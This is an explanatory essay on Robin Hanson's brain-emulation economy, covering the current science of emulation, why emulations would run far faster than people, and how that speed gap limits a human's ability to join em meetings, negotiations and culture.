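# Humans and Fast Brain Emulations: How a Speed Gap Limits Taking Part, and Whether Delegation Keeps Control

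## Brain emulations and the economy Hanson imagines

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. It would have the person's memories, skills and temperament, and it could talk, work and make plans. No one has built one, but economists and neuroscientists discuss emulations because they would differ from living people in two large ways. Anyone with the file and a spare computer could copy one. An emulation could also run faster than a brain, perhaps a thousand times faster, in which case it would experience almost three years while people living at the ordinary pace experienced one day.

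The economist Robin Hanson describes such a world in great detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He shortens "emulation" to "em" and defines an em as a computing device that closely mimics the signals passing through one particular human brain. An em therefore has a human mind, but Hanson uses "humans" to mean biological people, who can think only at ordinary speed.

### What an emulation needs

Hanson's scenario needs emulations of brains rather than simulations, because an em lawyer has to handle cases that the original person never met. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by going through the same internal chain of causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language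 model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up something plausible. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

Building one takes a scan, models of cells, and a computer to run them on.

The detailed scan comes after death. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers have complete connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and of the adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000. The largest human sample imaged at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre of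 cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells. The sample produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and a whole human brain would need 2 zettabytes or more, over a million times as much.

A connectome leaves out how strongly each connection acts, how it changes with learning, and how each cell responds to its input, so cell models have to supply these details. One common, simple model treats the neuron as a leaky store of charge that fires and resets when its input builds up to a threshold. Every cell model contains numbers that someone has to set, and the best way to set them is to record living neurons. However, electrodes in patients can record at most thousands of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues suspect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.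 Researchers would instead have to infer how a cell behaves from its shape, connections and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Work on the fruit fly suggests how much a map can do with very crude cell models. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues turned the fly connectome into a running model. They gave every neuron the same properties and tuned only the overall strength of a synapse, until activity in the sugar-sensing cells drove the neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, which is impressive for one free parameter. But its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, and it does not learn.

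Later claims about the fly go further than the science. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems published a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and called it an upload. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model rested on Shiu's paper and that Eon had not yet released the new part, the link between brain and body. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian article on whether a map of connections is enough to run a brain, separates what was measured in Shiu's model from what was assumed. The wiring and the number of contacts came from the map, and everything else was either another model's prediction or a single value used for the whole brain. In September 2026 a newer fly connectome prompted many online demonstrations in which fly brains appeared to play video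 games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most had no full loop from sensation to movement, and he concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

Raw computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show single cells, so the run tested the computers but did not emulate that person's brain. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), says it covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take about ten hours at the slowest rate. The processors spent much of that time waiting for signals from one another.

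A human emulation is probably decades away. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, gives three to eight years for the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish and "a few decades" for the human. Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. These estimates are not independent, since the Allen Institute was describing the same report. Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because the data will come from many brains. Hanson's economy depends on ems that are copies of particular people, with their training and habits, and Schons considers these even more speculative.

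### Clock time and subjective time

The speed factor, *s*, is the number of times faster than a human an emulation thinks. Clock time is time as a human or a wall clock measures it. Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, and the two are related simply:

subjective time = *s* × clock time

In Hanson's terms, a kilo-em has a speed factor of 1,000 and a milli-em has a speed factor of one thousandth. The Fudan run had a speed factor of roughly one hundredth.

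| Clock time | Subjective time at *s* = 16 | Subjective time at *s* = 1,000 | Subjective time at *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 16 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 16 minutes | 16.7 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 16 hours | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 16 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 year | 16 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

A working day that an em experiences as eight hours takes half an hour of clock time at a speed factor of 16, about 29 seconds at 1,000, and about 0.03 seconds at 1,000,000.

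A high speed factor gives an em more time to think but does not make it cleverer. A kilo-em given a problem on Monday morning can spend a subjective year on it and answer that evening. It still has the mental habits of the person whose brain was scanned, and it would make many of the same mistakes.

### Hanson's scenario

Hanson guesses that cheap ems may arrive within about a century, but he is mainly concerned with their consequences. He assumes that they have arrived and asks what standard economics, physics and social science imply.

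Most features of Hanson's economy follow from the ability to copy brain emulations, or ems. When an em is copied onto an available computer, both ems have the same memories up to that moment and separate experiences afterwards. An employer therefore has to train a worker only once and can then make a million copies.

If ems in some trade earn far more than it costs to rent the hardware they run on, someone can profit by renting another machine, starting another copy and offering its labour for slightly less. This continues until the gap has nearly closed. Hanson estimates that nearly all wages will have fallen to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time employers can choose among scans of 1,000 people and have 1,000 useful small adjustments to apply to them. An em can live on such a wage, but humans can no longer earn a living by working. In Hanson's picture,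 they live, mostly in comfort, on their investments in the em economy.

The typical working em is a kilo-em, which thinks about a thousand times as fast as an em at human speed and costs roughly a thousand times as much to run. The economy doubles about once a month, so it grows about 4,000-fold in a year. The whole era lasts only a year or two of clock time, and Hanson says he can tell little about what comes after.

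These changes seem slow to a kilo-em. A month of clock time is 83 subjective years to it, so the economy grows by less than one per cent per subjective year, and the era lasts one or two thousand subjective years. For a human, the same era lasts about a year or two.

### The assumptions, and the quarrel over growth

Hanson says he usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. If a law or a cartel restricted copying, wages could stay well above the cost of hardware. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could enforce such a restriction, but it would need close surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage.

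He also assumes that nobody can usefully redesign an em's mind beyond a limited set of adjustments, because brains remain poorly understood even after people learn to copy them. This lets him apply what is known about people to ems. It also means that a human who cannot keep up with a kilo-em lacks time rather than some higher faculty that the em has.

Hanson also assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. This assumption looks much weaker than it did in 2016. Schons's most optimistic date for a human emulation is still about two decades away, and language models can already finish a sentence as a person would. If other AI reached human level first, employers would have less use for em labour and Hanson's figures for wages and growth would need revising, but an em would still run at whatever speed its hardware allowed.

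The sharpest attack was on Hanson's claim that the economy would double every month, which Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of his, called the book's "single craziest claim" in a review on Econlib. Hanson had two arguments for it. First, existing 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If other machines made the remaining half at the same speed, or at a tenth of it, a printer could reproduce itself in one to five weeks. Second, if the next era outpaces industry by about as much as industry outpaced farming, or farming outpaced foraging, the economy would double in between a week and a month. Caplan objected that production is limited by zoning, scarce materials, good locations and the pace of humans doing any crucial task that ems do badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of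 Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could have cited such bottlenecks to rule out the leaps to farming and industry. He argued that obstacles delay the start of an era, and that a city or nation that might come to dominate the world by removing them has a strong incentive to do so.

Hanson's reply counters the view that so large a leap is impossible, but it gives much less support to the figure of one month. That figure rests on a printer that can so far make only half of itself and on a historical pattern with two instances. The speed gap does not depend on it. Hanson thinks faster minds should not increase growth much, and he gives more weight to factories that can produce labour as fast as other capital. An em could think a thousand times faster than a human even if the economy doubled only every ten years. Slower growth would give humans more years to react to the em economy, but it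 would not make a conversation with a kilo-em easier to follow.

Can humans in this world take part in what ems do, by sitting in their meetings, trading in their markets or voting in their politics? While a human sleeps on a proposal overnight, ems live through most of a subjective year. If humans cannot take part, can they still control what happens by choosing ems to act for them and judging the results? Caplan thought that the rich human owners in Hanson's scenario would, on the face of it, be "ultimately in charge", but a person can own something without directing it, even when everyone involved thinks at the same speed.

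## Why emulations would run faster than people

An emulation's speed depends on its hardware, so whoever runs one has to choose a speed and pay for it. Hanson analyzes this choice using supply and demand, with supply depending on the cost of making a mind think faster and demand on what somebody gains from the extra speed.

### What speed costs

Neurons are slow, each taking about 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs, but a brain has 86 billion of them working at the same time. A computer chip can calculate a neuron's next state in far less time, so one chip can simulate many neurons in turn and still keep pace with a living brain.

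If one chip can simulate a million neurons at human speed, 86,000 chips can simulate a whole brain of about 86 billion neurons. To double the speed, the owner buys another 86,000 chips and assigns half a million neurons to each. Each chip then updates its neurons in half the time, so the emulation thinks twice as fast at twice the hardware cost.

An emulation running twice as fast costs twice as much per hour of clock time, but it also gets twice as much thinking done, so the cost of a subjective hour stays the same. A year of work by an emulated lawyer costs the same whether it takes a year of clock time or, at 1,000 times the speed, under nine hours.

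Hanson thinks an emulation's cost stays roughly proportional to its speed from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. Hanson (2012), in the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, had put the upper end at ten million. He gives his reasoning in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, and uses "top cheap" speed to mean the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster. The fastest circuits can also switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster than a neuron reacts. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 of these cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

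The figure of 10,000 cycles is an assumption, but a reasonable one. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simple leaky-charge model of a neuron needs 80 to 800 arithmetic operations to simulate 20 milliseconds. A model that also follows the ions flowing through the cell's membrane needs several thousand to 20,000 or more, and modelling the cell's branches separately multiplies this number again.

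Hanson's choice of circuit matters more. An ordinary processor runs at about three billion cycles a second, so each cycle lasts about 200 times longer than the switching time he uses. At 10,000 ordinary cycles per neuron, the top speed factor falls to about 6,000, and reaching it requires a separate processor for every neuron. A kilo-em, with a speed factor of 1,000, would need one for every six neurons, or about 14 billion small, ordinary processors. A speed factor of a million would need processors far faster than any on sale.

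Above the top cheap speed, raising speed by one per cent raises the cost by more than one per cent. Hanson expects this extra cost to grow without limit as speed approaches some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed. He expects an emulation's owner to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware, and he acknowledges that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling turn out to limit speed more than hardware does.

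### Why very slow minds stop getting cheaper

Proportionality fails at the slow end too, because of memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains this with two ems, Anna and Ben. If Anna thinks twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, but she needs only as much memory as he does to hold the contents of her brain. If *c* is the yearly cost of computing at human speed and *m* is the yearly cost of memory, then

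yearly cost = *c* × *s* + *m*

The table shows what happens when *c* is $1,000,000 and *m* is $1. These prices are only for illustration.

| Speed factor | Computing | Memory | Total | Saved by halving the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1 | $1,000,001 | 50% |
| 1/1,000 | $1,000 | $1 | $1,001 | 50% |
| 1/1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | $2 | 25% |
| 1/10,000,000 | $0.10 | $1 | $1.10 | 5% |
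| 1/100,000,000 | $0.01 | $1 | $1.01 | 0.5% |

Slowing an em down stops being worthwhile at around the speed where computing and memory cost the same, *s* = *m*/*c*. According to Grace, Hanson combined her figures for the brain's memory and computing with present-day prices. He estimated that the slowest ems would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. An em running at that middle speed since the universe began would have experienced about one year.

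Hanson suggests that ems no longer wanted at work could retire and run at a thousandth of their former speed, which would cost about a thousandth as much.

An em's memory may cost more than these estimates imply. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing does. If an em's contents had to stay in fast memory beside the processors, *m* would be larger, and ems would be poor value even at some speeds well above Hanson's floor. Employers would then have another reason to run ems fast, since a fast em does more thinking with the same memory.

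### What anyone gains from speed

Hanson lists seven factors that affect how fast an em should run. Races, bargaining, close coordination and rest favour high speeds, while distance favours low ones. The size of an em's body and the speed of those it talks to can favour either.

An em that controls a physical object should react about as quickly as the object moves. Human limbs cannot swing back and forth more than about ten times a second, and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Quicker reactions would sometimes help, but not often enough to be worth the cost. Smaller bodies move faster and so need faster minds. The matching body for an em running at 16 times human speed is 16 times shorter than a person, and the body for a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, is about a millimetre tall. An em steering a supertanker can think slowly. Hanson guesses that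 about a fifth of em work would need a physical body, so this would set the speed of only a minority of ems.

Ems who often talk to each other benefit from running at similar speeds, so an em who mostly talks to humans has to stay near human speed.

Signals take time to travel, and a fast emulation notices delays that a slow one would miss. At any given distance, conversation becomes awkward above a certain speed, and that speed is lower for emulations whose colleagues are farther away.

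Long projects and competition are both reasons to run emulations faster. If the economy doubles every month, a project that takes a year of thinking at human speed will be badly out of date by the time it is finished. Kilo-ems could finish the same thinking within a day. Two firms racing to release the same kind of software would run their emulated programmers as fast as they could. The gain is smaller when a project also has to wait for a building to go up or a crop to grow.

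In a negotiation, an em that thinks faster than its opponent can consider more replies before it answers. The benefit goes largely to the faster em. If both sides speed up equally, neither gains an advantage, and both have paid for the extra thinking. Hanson expects this advantage in negotiation to make leaders faster than the ems they lead.

Speed can also reduce the need for coordination. One em running twice as fast could do a job that two ems would otherwise share, which would save them from having to keep explaining things to each other. The single em would probably be less suited to one half of the job, and would lose time switching between the halves. Hanson thinks this tradeoff is worthwhile when the parts have to fit together closely, as in large software projects and in the management of firms, where one very fast em might hold most of the senior posts.

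Finally, an em that rests at high speed is rarely away from work. If it works at human speed and spends its 16 subjective hours off duty at 1,000 times that speed, it is back in 58 seconds. A subjective hour costs about the same at either speed. Hanson therefore expects ems to run faster during leisure than during work.

### Why speeds would gather at a few values

Hanson expects ems to cluster into speed classes with wide gaps between them. If speed depended only on the task, ems would run at every speed from very slow to very fast. But an em that runs at 700 times human speed while all its colleagues run at 1,000 times has good reason to match them.

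In the 2012 talk, each class runs 16 times faster than the one below, which gives speed factors of 1, 16, 256, 4,096 and so on up to about 16 million. In *The Age of Em*, the ratio is near eight, which would give 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 starting from human speed. With fewer classes, each em shares its speed with more other ems but has less choice of a speed that suits its job.

One class of ems would run near human speed, because some ems would have to deal with humans, who cannot speed up. If a customer took ten seconds to answer a question, a kilo-em shop assistant, running at a thousand times human speed, would wait almost three subjective hours. An assistant running at human speed could serve the same customer for a thousandth of the price.

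Among themselves, most ems would run much faster. Hanson points out that ems slower than kilo-ems, which run 1,000 times as fast as people, would see their jobs change before their careers end. In an economy that doubles every month, a career has to fit into about a month of clock time for early training to stay useful, and a kilo-em experiences that month as 83 years. Ems much faster than that would find it hard to talk naturally across a city. Hanson estimates that typical ems would run between 250 and 4,000 times human speed. He expects the first ems to run near human speed and most later ones to speed up early in the era. Typical speeds might then fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

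The argument from careers depends on Hanson's doubtful growth figure. If the economy doubled every ten years, an em with a speed factor of only about eight could fit the same 83 years into one doubling. Ems could still run at a speed factor of 1,000, but they would need another reason to.

### Would a firm use fewer, faster workers?

If fast thinking costs no more per subjective hour, a firm has no obvious reason to keep any slow workers. Readers raised this objection to Hanson's 2012 talk, which described a firm with 256 workers and 64 junior managers running at one speed and a single boss running 21 times faster. One critic proposed replacing them with 16 workers, four managers and a boss, all running 16 times faster than the original workers. The smaller firm would do the same work in the same clock time with about a sixteenth of the memory, and its workers would gain experience more quickly.

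Hanson answered that faster ems have to be closer together to talk naturally, which means renting more expensive sites, so they would avoid running faster than their tasks required. The critic replied that even a fast em in a cheap district would have millions of others within easy reach, and could slow down on the rare occasions it needed to talk to someone far away. Hanson responded that an em needs to talk to the particular people its task involves, and that millions of strangers can't replace them. He expected hardware to be specialised for certain speeds, although a mind could move between machines. He also argued that most tasks have to be done at a particular time, and that finishing much earlier brings little reward.

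The critic's point about memory is weak if Hanson's estimates are right, since memory would be at most about a millionth of the cost of an em at human speed. Hanson's point about timing is much better. If 256 customers call at once, 16 fast workers each have to handle 16 slow conversations at the same time. Another reader added that a firm may need 256 different skills, as it would to translate a book into 256 languages.

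Neither reply covers a team whose members talk mostly to each other and can choose their own hours, such as a group writing a large program. The team could move to a cheap site and run as fast as its hardware allowed. Hanson seems to accept this in the book, where he puts faster ems in city centres but says the very fastest are often on the outskirts. The critic is right about self-contained work of this kind, and a firm doing it should prefer a few very fast ems to many slow ones unless it needs a wide range of skills.

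### Can the processors talk to each other fast enough?

Doubling the hardware doubles the speed only if processors can share their results with little delay. Neurons have thousands of connections, many to distant parts of the brain. As engineers divide a brain among more processors, each one has less to calculate but still has to receive signals from the others. Waiting for signals already slowed the Fudan simulation, which had about six million neurons on each processor. A kilo-em with six neurons per processor would divide the brain a million times more finely.

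Commenters on LessWrong, a discussion forum, have argued about how seriously communication between processors would limit an emulation's speed. In the worst case, every processor needs data on the whole brain's activity. An emulation that runs *s* times faster needs *s* times as many processors, and each must receive that data *s* times as often, so total traffic grows as *s*². Running 1,000 times faster would then require a million times as much traffic.

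A more hopeful commenter pointed out that nerve signals are slow and have to pass through the tissue in between. Engineers could give each processor a small cube of brain and connect it only to the six cubes touching it. Signals for distant regions would pass from cube to cube. Small cubes have more surface for their volume than large ones, so traffic still grows faster than computing, but only as *s*^(4/3). When *s* is 1,000, there is 10,000 times as much traffic, or ten times as much for each processor.

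Suppose that communication makes up half the cost of running an em at human speed, and that this cost grows in proportion to traffic. If traffic grows with speed *s* as *s*^(4/3), a kilo-em costs about 5,500 times as much as a human-speed em, instead of 1,000 times. If traffic grows as *s*², a kilo-em costs about 500,000 times as much, and hardly anyone would run one. The exponent depends on how well engineers can keep related neurons close together in the hardware.

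Energy use and hardware size are less serious worries at this speed. Processors use energy less efficiently at faster clock rates, but an owner can speed up an emulation without raising the clock rate by adding processors until each neuron has its own. The hardware also doesn't have to be as compact as a brain, because signals travel over a million times faster in circuits than in the quickest nerve fibres. A kilo-em's processors could be spread over nearly 200 metres before the length of the wires alone made their signals late.

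### How large the gap would be

Ems who serve human customers, patients or employers would mostly run near human speed. Ems who operate large machines could run at that speed or slower.

Emulations doing ordinary work with one another could plausibly run at about 1,000 times human speed if the economy doubles about every month and communication between processors does not make costs rise much faster than speed. If growth were closer to today's rate, many of these emulations would have little reason to run at more than about ten times human speed.

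Ems in programming, design, bargaining and senior management have reasons to run fast at any rate of growth, because a faster team can beat a rival or avoid having to coordinate many workers. A speed factor in the hundreds or low thousands is a fair guess for these jobs, if the links between processors are cheap enough. Hanson's factor of a million has much less support. It needs processors that nobody sells and very cheap communication, and it would suit only small teams that can work without waiting for anyone else.

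The speed gap would therefore be smallest in jobs where humans deal with ems directly, and largest where ems design products, settle contracts and run firms.

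## What happens when a human joins a fast conversation

Suppose Maria, a human, owns a chain of shops, and a kilo-em, which thinks 1,000 times as fast as she does, manages its finances. The kilo-em could slow down to talk to her, but suppose it stays at its usual speed.

### One exchange, step by step

Maria asks, "Can we afford to open another shop before the end of the year?" The sentence takes her five seconds to say. For the em it lasts 83 minutes, or about six minutes a word. The em can't hear her voice directly, because a sound that vibrates 200 times a second reaches it as one vibration every five subjective seconds. Software has to turn her speech into text, or record it and play it back 1,000 times faster.

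The em can probably guess Maria's question long before she finishes it, and can spend the rest of the 83 minutes going through the accounts. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay on the reaction speeds of people and AI systems, puts the switching rate of natural conversation at about five to ten times a second. If the em answers a fifth of a second after Maria stops, she notices no pause, but the em has had another three minutes to choose its words.

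The em speaks its answer in five subjective seconds, which is five thousandths of a second on the clock. Maria would hear a click, so a computer has to stretch the answer to five seconds of clock time, during which another 83 minutes pass for the em. Maria thinks for two seconds, or 33 minutes of the em's time, and begins her next sentence.

The whole round takes about 12 seconds, so an em could fit two rounds into what it experiences as an eight-hour working day. An hour-long conversation lasts about 42 days for the em.

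Maria may find the em delightful to talk to because it replies at once and always has the figures ready, but the em would see her hardly move. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) repeats an illustration from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's watches a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours. A fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, so at that speed it would seem to last just over an hour rather than several. For a kilo-em, it would seem to last between six and seven minutes.

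io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* predicts that most ems would find conversation with humans excruciating. But a fast mind need not sit and watch. In the comments on *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, an essay about minds that run a million times faster than ours, one reader points out that such a mind can simply wait as long as it takes, and another would go to sleep for a few milliseconds. A reader of Henson's *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (2012) suggests that a mind running 1,000 times faster could manage 1,000 times as many projects at once. Maria's em could talk to hundreds of other humans between her sentences.

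These are good answers to the problem of boredom, and they show that a human can hold a conversation with one fast em that is willing to wait. They help her much less if she joins a meeting of ten kilo-ems. Either all ten wait for her, or the discussion goes on without her. If it goes on, the others talk for 83 minutes of their time while she asks her question, and the meeting may well end before she finishes asking it.

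### Distance and the response loop

Fast ems also have trouble talking to each other over long distances. Hanson wrote in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger to a fast upload, his earlier word for an em.

Ems can meet in virtual reality as if they shared a room, even when their hardware is far apart, as long as signals arrive before anyone notices a delay. Hanson says that kilo-ems need to be within 15 kilometres of each other. His figure follows from a human's fastest reaction time, which he puts at about 0.1 seconds:

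1. A kilo-em has the same reaction time in subjective terms, so it reacts in 0.0001 seconds of clock time.
2. Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, so it covers 30 kilometres in 0.0001 seconds.
3. A signal has to reach the other em and come back, which leaves 15 kilometres each way.

If *c* is the speed of light and *r* is the reaction time, then

greatest distance = *c* × *r* / (2 × *s*)

After rounding, the formula also gives the distances in Hanson's 2012 talk: 1,000 kilometres at a speed factor of 16, 60 kilometres at 256 and one metre at 16 million. The distances would be shorter over real networks. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, so kilo-ems could be separated by at most about ten kilometres of cable.

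How far apart fast minds can be and still hold a conversation depends heavily on how much delay people will put up with. Henson allows a round trip of two subjective seconds, as on a poor telephone line, and finds that minds running a million times faster than humans could be 300 metres apart. By the same rule, kilo-ems could be 300 kilometres apart. Hanson's stricter limit seems better for a meeting. According to a language column in The Economist, even small delays on video calls stop speakers from timing their turns properly, and can make someone who thinks they are answering frankly seem cagey.

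Under either limit, a fast em would still have many others to talk to. Henson imagines a hollow sphere 300 metres across, cooled by the deep ocean and covered with a single layer of computers the size of coffee cups. It could hold 28 million people running a million times faster than humans, all close enough to telephone one another. Ems farther away could still exchange written messages. Henson says a message to the opposite side of the Earth and back would take three subjective days at that speed, but travelling the 40,000 kilometres at the speed of light would take about a day and a half. For kilo-ems, it would take just over two minutes.

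Maria's problem is different. Her delay comes from her own senses, brain and muscles, so moving her next to the em's hardware does not solve it. Her response loop is the clock time she needs to perceive something, decide and get an answer back. *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* gives 150 milliseconds as about the fastest that people can react. Even if Maria only has to press a button already under her finger when a light comes on, a kilo-em experiences a wait of two and a half minutes.

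A spoken reply takes much longer, perhaps ten seconds, which is almost three hours for the em. In ten seconds, light could travel 1.5 million kilometres and back. So Maria, sitting beside the computer, replies as late as another kilo-em would from that distance, which is almost four times as far away as the Moon.

Financial markets already have both kinds of delay. Henson quotes a talk by Kevin Slavin about trading firms that put their computers in buildings near the point where the internet enters New York, because a program five microseconds behind its rivals loses. The firms could shorten the cables, but they could do little to reduce the 500,000 microseconds that Slavin says a person takes to click a mouse.

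More screens would not help Maria answer sooner either. A commenter on *Subjective relativity* distinguishes latency, the time a message takes to arrive, from bandwidth, the amount of information that arrives each second. Extra screens increase bandwidth but do not reduce latency, and Maria may answer later because she has more to read.

### How many turns a human gets

Whether Maria can take part in something depends on how long it lasts on the clock. Let *L* be the subjective time that ems spend on it. If they are held up only by their own thinking and talking, it lasts *L*/*s*. If Maria's response loop is *h*, then

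number of turns = *L* / (*s* × *h*)

This calculated result is a maximum because it assumes that Maria is awake, she answers without a break, and the ems listen every time. The table gives the results for kilo-ems. A ten-second loop is long enough for a brief spoken answer, and a one-day loop gives a person time to read, ask for advice and sleep.

| Event, in the ems' time | Clock time | Turns if *h* is 10 seconds | Turns if *h* is 1 day |
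|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour meeting | 3.6 seconds | 0.4 | 0.00004 |
| Eight-hour working day | 29 seconds | 3 | 0.0003 |
| One week's negotiation | 10 minutes | 60 | 0.007 |
| One-year project | 8.8 hours | 3,200 | 0.4 |
| Ten-year political process | 3.7 days | 32,000 | 3.7 |
| A century | 37 days | 320,000 | 37 |

Humans can take almost no part in the one-hour meeting, which lasts 3.6 seconds for them. Clark (2024), in his newsletter on AI research, discusses work from the California Institute of Technology that puts a person's rate of handling information at about ten bits a second. At that rate, Maria could handle 36 bits during the meeting, or a few words. She could say yes or no if she already knew the question. Otherwise she would have to send her views in advance, and she might have little time to write them. If the ems announced the meeting a week ahead by their own clock, she would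 have ten minutes' warning.

She can take sixty turns in a week's negotiation only if they are simple. Reading a page takes about two minutes, so five pages would use up the whole negotiation. A 20-page contract would take her 40 minutes, by which time the ems would have spent almost a month on other things. The turns she needs most, where a clause is obscure or a large sum is at stake, also take her the longest.

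The ten-year political process gives Maria enough time to read the main proposals, sleep on them and reply three times, but her replies would arrive late. If she takes a day to answer a kilo-em's question, the em waits 2.7 years. Henson mentions Magellan's expedition, which set out in 1519 and was out of touch for three years until the survivors returned. People at home could still use their news that the Earth is round all the way, but not their opinion on last year's harvest. Similarly, Maria's considered answer is useful on matters that change little over 2.7 years of em life, such as what she wants her money to pay for, but nearly useless on the wording of a motion.

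The number of turns Maria gets depends on the speed factor, *s*. With a ten-second response loop, she gets 360/*s* turns in a meeting that lasts an hour for the ems. At a speed factor of ten, which may be as fast as many ordinary ems have reason to run if the economy grows slowly, the meeting lasts six minutes for her and she gets 36 turns. The ems would wait 100 subjective seconds for each reply, which is tedious but manageable with a patient chairman. At a speed factor of 100, she gets three or four turns, each after a subjective wait of nearly 17 minutes. Somewhere between those speeds, a human can no longer take part even as a slow member, and the ems can only consult her once or twice.

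Some events take the same amount of time however quickly ems think. *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* is an online essay that uses slow-motion film to convey how a fast AI might see people. One commenter objects that even a very fast mind may have to act through physical processes that take as long as they do today. For example, builders usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. If the ems in charge of a building have to wait for that test, Maria can consider the plans 28 times, taking a day each time, while the ems live through 77 years. For work of this kind, the number of turns is the clock time divided by *h* and does not depend on the speed factor.

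Humans could therefore follow the building of a dam more easily than the argument about whether to build it.

### Watching the recording

Maria can still find out what happened at the meeting she missed. According to Hanson, ems save audio-visual recordings of their lives, so if the participants let her, she can replay the one-hour meeting at a speed she can follow. The replay takes her an hour, during which the ems live through almost 42 more days. By the time she sees them vote, they may have already carried out the decision and reversed it.

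If she keeps watching, she falls further behind. By Hanson's figures, every hour she spends on one kilo-em's recordings leaves another 999 hours unwatched. If she watches for a full day without sleeping, she sees one day of the em's life while the em lives 2.7 years. At normal speed she can see at most a thousandth of the em's life as it happens, and less if she stops to eat and sleep. If she watched for eight hours a day for 50 years, she would get through what a single kilo-em records in about six calendar days. Playing everything at double speed would raise this to 12 days.

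She would also be watching only one em. A firm of 1,000 kilo-ems records a million hours in every clock hour.

Recordings let Maria check a particular event. If money goes missing, she can watch the ten minutes in which someone moved it, and her slowness hardly matters because the recording will still be there. But somebody faster would usually have to tell her which ten minutes to watch. She can't change what she sees on the screen, at most what the ems do next, and how often she needs to look to do that is a question about supervision.

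### Shared experience and friendship

Humans and ems could still share recordings, such as a song that each plays at their own speed. They could not easily listen to it together, because a three-minute song played for humans would last 50 hours for a kilo-em, and the kilo-em's version would be over in less than a fifth of a second for a human.

Culture would also change too fast for humans to keep up. Hanson told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that the fastest ems would find any culture they shared with slower ones "intolerably slow". A slow em might speed up for a while, visit a fast culture and discover a new kind of music. By the time it had returned to its own speed and told its friends, the fast ems would have moved on. Humans are worse off, because they cannot speed up for the visit. If Maria spends half an hour reading about the latest fashion among kilo-ems, about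 three weeks have passed for them when she finishes.

Bryan Caplan, in his Econlib review, expected ems to develop a "radically separate identity and social network" within a few of their own generations. For kilo-ems, three generations of 25 years take 27 days. The separation might take longer than Caplan thought, because ems remember being human or are copied from someone who did, but even ten generations would take only three months.

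Hanson is less troubled by this than Fitch. He compares humans to farmers before the industrial revolution, who could have complained that factories would marginalize their farming children, or could have sent the children to the city to learn its ways. He thinks people with em descendants have the same choice. The comparison leaves out the difference in speed. A farmer who stayed behind could visit his daughter in the city and talk to her over dinner. If Maria's daughter became a kilo-em, a two-hour dinner would last 83 days for the daughter.

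If Maria called an em friend every Sunday, and the em ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would live for 19 years between calls. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries. At that speed, 300 subjective years pass in less than four months, so Maria could meet an em at the start of its career in spring and hear of its retirement in summer. She might get to know it properly only after it retired, when it could slow to a thousandth of its old speed and think as fast as she does.

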